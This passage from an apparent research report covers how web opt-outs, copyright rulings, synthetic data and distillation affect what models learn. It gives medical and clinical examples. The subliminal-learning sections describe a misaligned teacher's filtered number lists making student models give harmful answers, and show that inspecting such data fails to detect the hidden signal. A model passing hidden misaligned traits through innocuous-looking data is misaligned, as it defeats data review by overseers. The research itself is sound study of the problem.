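However, the filtered model was worse at two narrower skills: recalling facts that appear in tables and lists, and resisting false statements written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that news articles help models recognize false claims.

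#### Specialist knowledge

For specialist subjects, the researchers used a design that needed less compute. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion. In some runs, they put back the opted-out pages from one group of major sites. The table compares each of those runs with one that used only filtered text.

| Test | Pages put back | Score without them | Score with them |
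|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research questions | Medical | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Health and science claims | Medical | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Facts from Reuters articles | News | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| School and college science | Mathematics and science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical pages made a noticeable difference. They came from nine sites, including the consumer health site WebMD and the research publisher BioMed Central, and raised scores on two tests by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Putting back news or mathematics pages instead changed the same scores by less, and those changes give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. But in a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens, the medical pages raised one of these scores by 0.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4.

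The medical group was also the largest, at about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. So medical sites may have mattered more because they held more text, not only because their knowledge was harder to replace.

#### Why the news barely mattered

Copies of blocked pages on other sites explain part of the result. In the unfiltered data, 0.354 percent of documents shared a 50-word passage with a New York Times page. Filtering lowered this only to 0.267 percent, because blogs and other sites had quoted or republished the newspaper's articles. The site Medical Xpress had also blocked crawlers, but it had republished much of its content from universities and news agencies.

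The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in New York Times articles, on which guessing would score 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored 28.9 percent and the filtered one 27.5, so filtering removed about a third of a very small lead over guessing. A filtered model trained on 17 times as much text scored 30.2 percent. At least on this test, more text from other sources made up for the missing articles. The filtered model was also slightly less likely to reproduce the newspaper's wording, so the opt-out protected the publisher's copyright more than it limited the model's knowledge.

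These results come from small models, which can't memorize much, and Fan and colleagues don't know whether the gap would grow with model size, as it did for viral proteins. Their comparison also leaves out some of the effect of opting out. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so even the "unfiltered" data lacked anything that sites had published after blocking its crawler. The experiment measures the loss of old pages from sites that opted out later, and the loss could be greater for a model that depends on recent specialist material.

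### The law in late 2026

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Rights holders can reserve online material with a machine-readable notice, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Research organizations have a separate exception that a website's terms can't override.

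Courts have not settled what counts as a valid opt-out. According to Lawenda, German judges have differed on whether an ordinary written sentence is enough, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not ruled by October 2026. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. It is also unclear whether a platform's default setting expresses the owner's decision, which matters a great deal for the Czech sites. A case before the EU's Court of Justice, still pending in October, concerns whether training a language model involves copying at all.

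In the US, the main question is whether training is fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Courts had not settled this by 5 November, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for the developers on training with books, but each decision depended on its own facts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered the company's library of pirated books separately and did not excuse it. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, with court approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of harm to their market might win.

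In September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. It rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes the rights holders' case that it also threatens chatbot developers. But its effect on chatbots is uncertain, because the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

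None of these US cases made a developer remove anything from a working model. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and destroy the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to withdraw or retrain a model. Ross had already shut down its platform in 2021. The Munich ruling on song lyrics comes closer to requiring removal, because the court found copies inside OpenAI's models. Copyright claims can make training much more expensive, but so far they haven't removed the capabilities it produces.

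### Old copies and sensitive data

A robots.txt file doesn't remove pages that crawlers have already collected. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) draws on 104 Common Crawl collections from 2013 to 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 percent of FineWeb-Edu's pre-2024 text came from sites that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Whoever holds the old files decides whether to keep using them, as with the biobank copies that researchers had downloaded. Some developers honor later opt-outs. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers applied current crawler blocks to text collected years earlier.

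In the earlier formula for a gate's effect, D is the opted-out pages and D′ is the rest of the web. The difference between them is about zero for general knowledge and perhaps two points for medicine. Old copies and crawlers that ignore robots.txt raise q, the share of developers who get the data anyway, which shrinks the effect further.

Opting out should work better for facts that only a few sites publish. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, dropped questions whose listed sources had opted out of AI use. This removed 30.4 percent of the questions, many of them on niche subjects, which suggests that much specialist information is on sites that opt out. The paper doesn't report whether other sites had the same answers.

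Robots.txt is a poor choice for sensitive data, even when the data is first published. If a laboratory posts hazardous measurements and disallows crawlers from that folder, crawlers that obey the file will stay away. But the file is public, so anyone looking for the measurements can use it to find them. A login would at least let the laboratory decide who gets a copy, if it was in place before the first download.

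Widespread opt-outs could also change models in ways publishers didn't intend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46 percent of FineWeb's text in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025, while the share from highly partisan outlets grew. But their measure of educational quality did not decline, and they didn't train models to see whether the change affected political answers. Fan and colleagues' filtered model was worse at resisting false claims, which is consistent with the concern that opt-outs could have unintended effects.

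### What publishers ask for

Publishers mostly object that AI companies take their work and give little in return. According to Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to one for Anthropic's. Some publishers now want to charge for each page a crawler fetches, but Chen, Canini and colleagues point out that a company could pay for one fetch and use the stored copy to answer many people.

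Publishers also want credit and control over how others use their work. Longpre and colleagues classified websites' terms using categories that covered crawling, AI use, commercial or personal use, and competing services. Shoptet's settings distinguish between search, AI answers and training, but a site owner can't use them to allow training only if the model refuses to help with weapons or doesn't flatter its users.

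According to Fan and colleagues, The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft alleges that ChatGPT reproduced the newspaper's articles and also invented articles that it attributed to the Times. A license could require a developer to reduce such errors, which would protect the newspaper's reputation but do little to change the model's behavior on other subjects.

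## Synthetic data as a substitute for restricted data

Blocking crawlers costs developers little because the rest of the web covers most of the same ground. When no other source exists, a developer can still try to manufacture one. Synthetic data comes in four main kinds:

- text that a model writes, such as the stories about well-behaved AI in the alignment experiments
- answers copied from a stronger model, the "teacher", to train a weaker one, the "student", which developers call distillation
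- simulated records, such as invented patients with diagnoses and dates
- data that has passed an outside test, such as a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a proof) or a laboratory experiment

These kinds of synthetic data overlap, since a developer can also test a teacher model's answers. How well each kind replaces restricted data depends mostly on where its information comes from.

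### What a model can't get from its own output

Let W be the part of the world a model should learn about, D the data collected from it, and S the synthetic data generated by a model trained on D. Then

I(W;S) ≤ I(W;D)

where I is the information one variable carries about another, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. If the model's only contact with W is through D, nothing it generates can carry more information about W than D did.

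This result is the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to language models. The proof splits the information that D and S jointly carry about W in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;S|D) = I(W;S) + I(W;D|S)

The vertical bar means "given". S is made from D plus random choices, so it adds no information about W once D is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(W;S) can't exceed I(W;D).

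Suppose a mutation is equally likely to help a virus spread or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. A laboratory report that is right 90 percent of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model learned the report's finding incorrectly, the model's answer has an 82 percent chance of being right and carries about 0.32 bits. Even if the developer had the model write a million articles about the mutation, together they would carry no more than 0.32 bits.

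The bound limits how much information synthetic data can carry, but not how useful the data can be for training. A clear rewrite of a muddled textbook may teach a model more than the original, and synthetic stories can change a model's dispositions without adding any facts. D also includes everything the generator was trained on. If a gated fact follows from public sources, a model may be able to work it out, and the bound does not rule this out.

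### How an outside check adds information

Now let C be the result of a check that draws on something other than D. The bound becomes

I(W;S) ≤ I(W;D) + I(W;C|D)

and the extra term is whatever the check reveals about W beyond what D already did. If a model writes 100 attempted proofs and only three are valid, training on all of them would mostly teach it mistakes. A proof checker can pick out the three. The model's randomness supplies the variety, and the checker supplies the selection.

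The check on synthetic data has to stay independent of the model being trained. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own earlier judgments of whether chatbot answers met users' requirements, which it had to infer. Although the answers stayed the same, its judgments grew steadily harsher until it rejected nearly every answer. Even an independent check has limits. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that filtering brings short-term gains, but in the long run a model converges on the checker's knowledge, including its biases.

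In mathematics and programming, good checks are easy to run. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program against tests, so a developer can generate millions of attempts and keep the successes. Li and colleagues cite systems built on such checks that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The axioms already determine which proofs are valid, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the checker, but real models learn from it because they can't check proofs reliably themselves.

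Restricting a collection of solved problems would therefore do little to limit a model's mathematical ability. The same is true for much of hacking, because running an attempted exploit on a test machine shows whether it works.

Synthetic data can't replace measurements of disease outcomes. Suppose only one biobank has measured a certain blood protein. A developer without access could generate ten million patients, each with a protein level and a date of heart failure, but the relation between the two would not be based on measurements. Having a cardiologist remove the impossible records would add only what cardiologists already know. To find out whether the protein predicts heart failure, someone has to measure it in real people and wait to see who develops the disease. A rival to UK Biobank that started recruiting now would be 16 to 20 years behind on follow-up.

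Laboratory biology falls somewhere in between. When the Arc Institute tested the viral genomes that Evo 2 had designed, each test produced new experimental data. A developer can make its own substitute for gated measurements if it has a good laboratory, but not with computers alone.

### Patients simulated from rules

Synthea, the best-known simulator of patient records, uses no real records. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) explain in *PySynthea* that Synthea represents each disease as a chart of possible steps. In the chart for ear infections, a child's risk depends on age, an infection leads to a doctor's visit, and the visit may lead to an antibiotic or a painkiller. Synthea takes each invented person through such charts from birth to death, choosing among the steps at random. It uses census figures to set the makeup of the population.

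*The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared real statistics with data on about 1.2 million Massachusetts residents simulated by Synthea. None of the simulated patients had complications after a hip or knee replacement, compared with 2.9 percent of real patients in the state. Of 409 simulated hospital admissions for a flare-up of chronic lung disease, 0.7 percent ended in death within 30 days, compared with 7 percent of real admissions. A looser definition of those admissions raised the simulated rate to 5.7 percent. No simulated patient with high blood pressure got it under control, while about three quarters of real patients did.

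These figures are old, and Synthea's developers may have fixed the errors. But any simulator built on clinical guidelines leaves out complications unless somebody adds them, because guidelines describe how care should go.

A model trained on simulated patient records mostly learns the simulator's rules. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for predicting lung cancer and stroke in patients simulated by Synthea, and attributes the scores to those rules. *Synthetic Health Data Can Augment Community Research Efforts* compared real data on American veterans with Covid-19 to synthetic data from two sources, Synthea and a generator trained on real records. Models trained on either kind of synthetic data identified known risk factors, but their scores were systematically inflated because synthetic patients were easier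 to predict than real ones.

### Generators trained on real patients

A generator trained on real records can pass on patterns that nobody has written down. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* used its model, Delphi-2M, to generate complete health histories, then trained a second model only on those. It tested both models on real UK Biobank participants by AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to someone who develops a disease than to someone of similar age and the same sex who doesn't. The original model averaged about 0.76 and the model trained on synthetic histories 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5.

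*High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with records from Andalusia in southern Spain. Its generator, trained on nearly a million people with diabetes, produced 800,000 synthetic patients at a time. Models trained on the synthetic patients predicted kidney disease about as well as models trained on real ones. But the synthetic records contained inconsistencies between the sexes that standard quality measures had missed. A developer who looked only at the prediction score could easily overlook them.

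How well synthetic data substitutes for real data varies by task. In *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), training on synthetic records alone matched training on real data on two of four tasks, predicting hospitalization and predicting stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Adding synthetic records to real ones modestly improved results on all four. Extra examples can help a model make better use of what the data already contains, so this improvement is consistent with the information bound. Ortuño and colleagues saw no improvement from adding synthetic data, probably because their real dataset was already large.

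Some generators simulate the future of a particular patient instead of inventing a population. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on more than 200 million records from a Tokyo hospital. Given a real patient's history, it simulates the following week, including laboratory results and event times to the minute. Across patients, the simulated rates of diagnoses, drug orders and tests correlated with the real ones at above 0.98. The tests used patients from the same hospital, so they don't show how well the simulator would work elsewhere.

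If UK Biobank withheld its records but let anyone download Delphi-2M's synthetic histories, withholding the records would have almost no effect on this capability. The difference between D and D′ in the earlier formula would be about 0.02, while the original model beats guessing by 0.26.

Privacy technology doesn't necessarily change that. Ortuño and colleagues trained their generator with differential privacy, and most of the predictive skill still came through.

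### When a generator needs its own gate

A generator can also expose individuals if it memorizes their records. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) proposes a test for this. Before training, the custodian adds a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. Nothing in the medical history predicts the label, so a model that gets the labels right more often than chance must have memorized something from the records.

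Researchers tried the memorization test on a small model that they had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients from MIMIC, a collection of Boston hospital records. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete confidence in the right label, the model averaged 0.97 for patients in its training data and almost exactly 0 for other patients. Given enough of a training patient's history, it could also reproduce the next 100 entries almost perfectly. These results are evidence that the test detects memorization, but they don't show that ordinary generators memorize this much, because this model was overtrained on purpose.

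Regulators don't have a settled way to clear synthetic records for release. DARE UK's *Are synthetic health data ‘personal data’?*, a summary of a report commissioned by Britain's medicines regulator, finds that the default is to treat data generated from real patients as personal. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* argues that no robust method can certify a synthetic dataset as anonymous. UCLH, a London hospital trust, has a sensible rule. It always allows the release of synthetic data made independently of real records, but requires an assessment of anything derived from them. UK Biobank is stricter, and treats access to a model that could generate equivalent records as access to the records themselves.

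All of these rules concern disclosure. A custodian that also wanted to limit capabilities would need to know what a model could learn from the generator's output. The most direct way to find out is to train a model on that output, as Delphi-2M's developers did.

### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

A reviewer can at least see what data about synthetic patients is about. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the subject of the data gave no clue to what a model would learn from it.

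The experiment needed a teacher and a student that started as the same model. The researchers instructed the teacher to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and fine-tuned the student on the remaining numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Code written by the teacher had a similar effect. When the teacher was misaligned, its numbers made the student produce harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

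van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on smaller models. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered completions. In the most dramatic case, a version of Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Lists of chess moves also worked, though less well. But the effect was uneven. Some animals became less popular after training on their own numbers, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect.

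The original explanation for how a student model picks up a love of owls from another model's numbers depends on the two sharing a starting model. Training a model to love owls shifts its weights, which slightly changes everything else it writes, including numbers. If a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction, and it comes to love owls too. This needn't happen in a student with different starting weights.

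Later work mostly supports this account but weakens the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer across models, but much less than within one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then ran thousands of trials with small models and found at least some transfer in every setup they tried. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal ended up higher than every comparison student's, and the median increase in those cases.

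| Teacher and student | Trials that beat every comparison student | Median increase in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, but having one makes a very large difference. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after the student had been trained for so long that it got worse at ordinary language, which a developer would normally avoid.

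Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in about 50 percent of answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, and in about 13 percent when the instructions were blank. Tang and colleagues got transfer when fine-tuning all the weights, though in a very small model. Subliminal learning therefore seems real but fragile, and most of the evidence concerns favorite animals.

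### Why inspecting the numbers would not have helped

A filter for dangerous or biased text would pass these datasets because they contain only numbers. A statistical test may not do much better. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Both datasets overused numbers such as 123 and 678, so these obvious patterns did not help tell them apart.

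Tang and colleagues' results suggest that detection may be slightly easier. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived, so the signal was largely in the frequencies. An inspector who also had numbers from an unmodified copy of the teacher might notice a difference in frequencies, but would struggle to tell that it reflected a preference for owls. In OLMo, only 5 to 36 percent of the transfer survived, so comparing frequencies would miss most of the signal.

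More elaborate methods may do better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights, and cites another team that recovered a teacher's trait from the data with an automated search over prompts. The first method can find a trait only after the student has acquired it. Inspecting the data alone can't establish whether it is safe, because the same numbers can be harmless to one student and change another.

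A data custodian who accepts synthetic contributions should record which model produced them and, if possible, what that model was trained on. Testing the teacher model's behavior isn't enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference had appeared in their own training documents.

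### Distillation at leading developers

The clearest public examples of distillation come from open-weight models. Tang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2, released in 2024, as an example of training smaller models on a larger model's probabilities for each next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the finished text because they include likely alternatives to each token. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. Li and colleagues also describe DeepSeek and Xiaomi testing AI agents' work by running it in isolated computing environments, so current practice combines distillation with outside checks.

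Some distillation happens without the agreement of the teacher's owner, as in the fraudulent-account campaigns that Anthropic reported.

In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In their main comparison, sharing a starting model did not consistently strengthen the transfer. The preference transfers partly because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear". When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained in pairs that shared a model. Choosing a teacher from another model family therefore gives developers who use this method little protection against unwanted traits.

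### When distillation carries a gated capability onward

Suppose a biobank keeps the heart-failure model inside its secure environment and lets hospitals query it. An outsider with an account invents 100,000 patient histories, collects a risk score for each and trains a new model on the results. The new model could predict heart failure nearly as well as the original without training on any real patient records. The information bound still holds, but the new model is now limited by what the original learned from the restricted records rather than by what data the outsider could collect. The biobank's restrictions on its data are therefore only as effective as its restrictions on querying the model.

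This works only if the teacher has learned the capability, the questions draw it out, and the student can learn it from the answers. A student that trains only on answers about diabetes will learn little about heart failure. A chatbot that reliably refuses questions about dangerous viruses also keeps that knowledge out of its students' training data. Subliminal learning is a possible exception, but there is little evidence that it transfers capabilities. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions experiments in which a student learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task very different from learning virology.

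Limiting the number of queries gives only partial protection against copying. A hospital that checks 200 patients a day sends 73,000 queries a year, so someone copying the model slowly could look much like a busy hospital. The custodian could also make each answer less informative. A risk rounded to the nearest percent has 101 possible values and carries at most about 6.7 bits of information, while "low", "medium" or "high" carries at most about 1.6. Coarser answers would slow down copying, but they would also give doctors less detail.

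Distillation can also undo a developer's own exclusions. If a company removes hazardous text from its training data but then trains on answers from a competitor's model that did see such text, its own model may learn some of the excluded knowledge anyway. The company would have to filter those answers as carefully as it filtered the web, and even that might not stop its model from picking up the other model's dispositions.

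A custodian could also benefit from the same technique. NHS England, for example, could have Foresight estimate the risk of heart attacks for a million invented patients, train a small new model on those estimates alone, and release it instead of Foresight. The small model would learn one approved outcome and very little about the thousands of others. It would still need a check for leaks, and the evidence on subliminal learning suggests training it from newly initialized weights rather than from a copy of Foresight.
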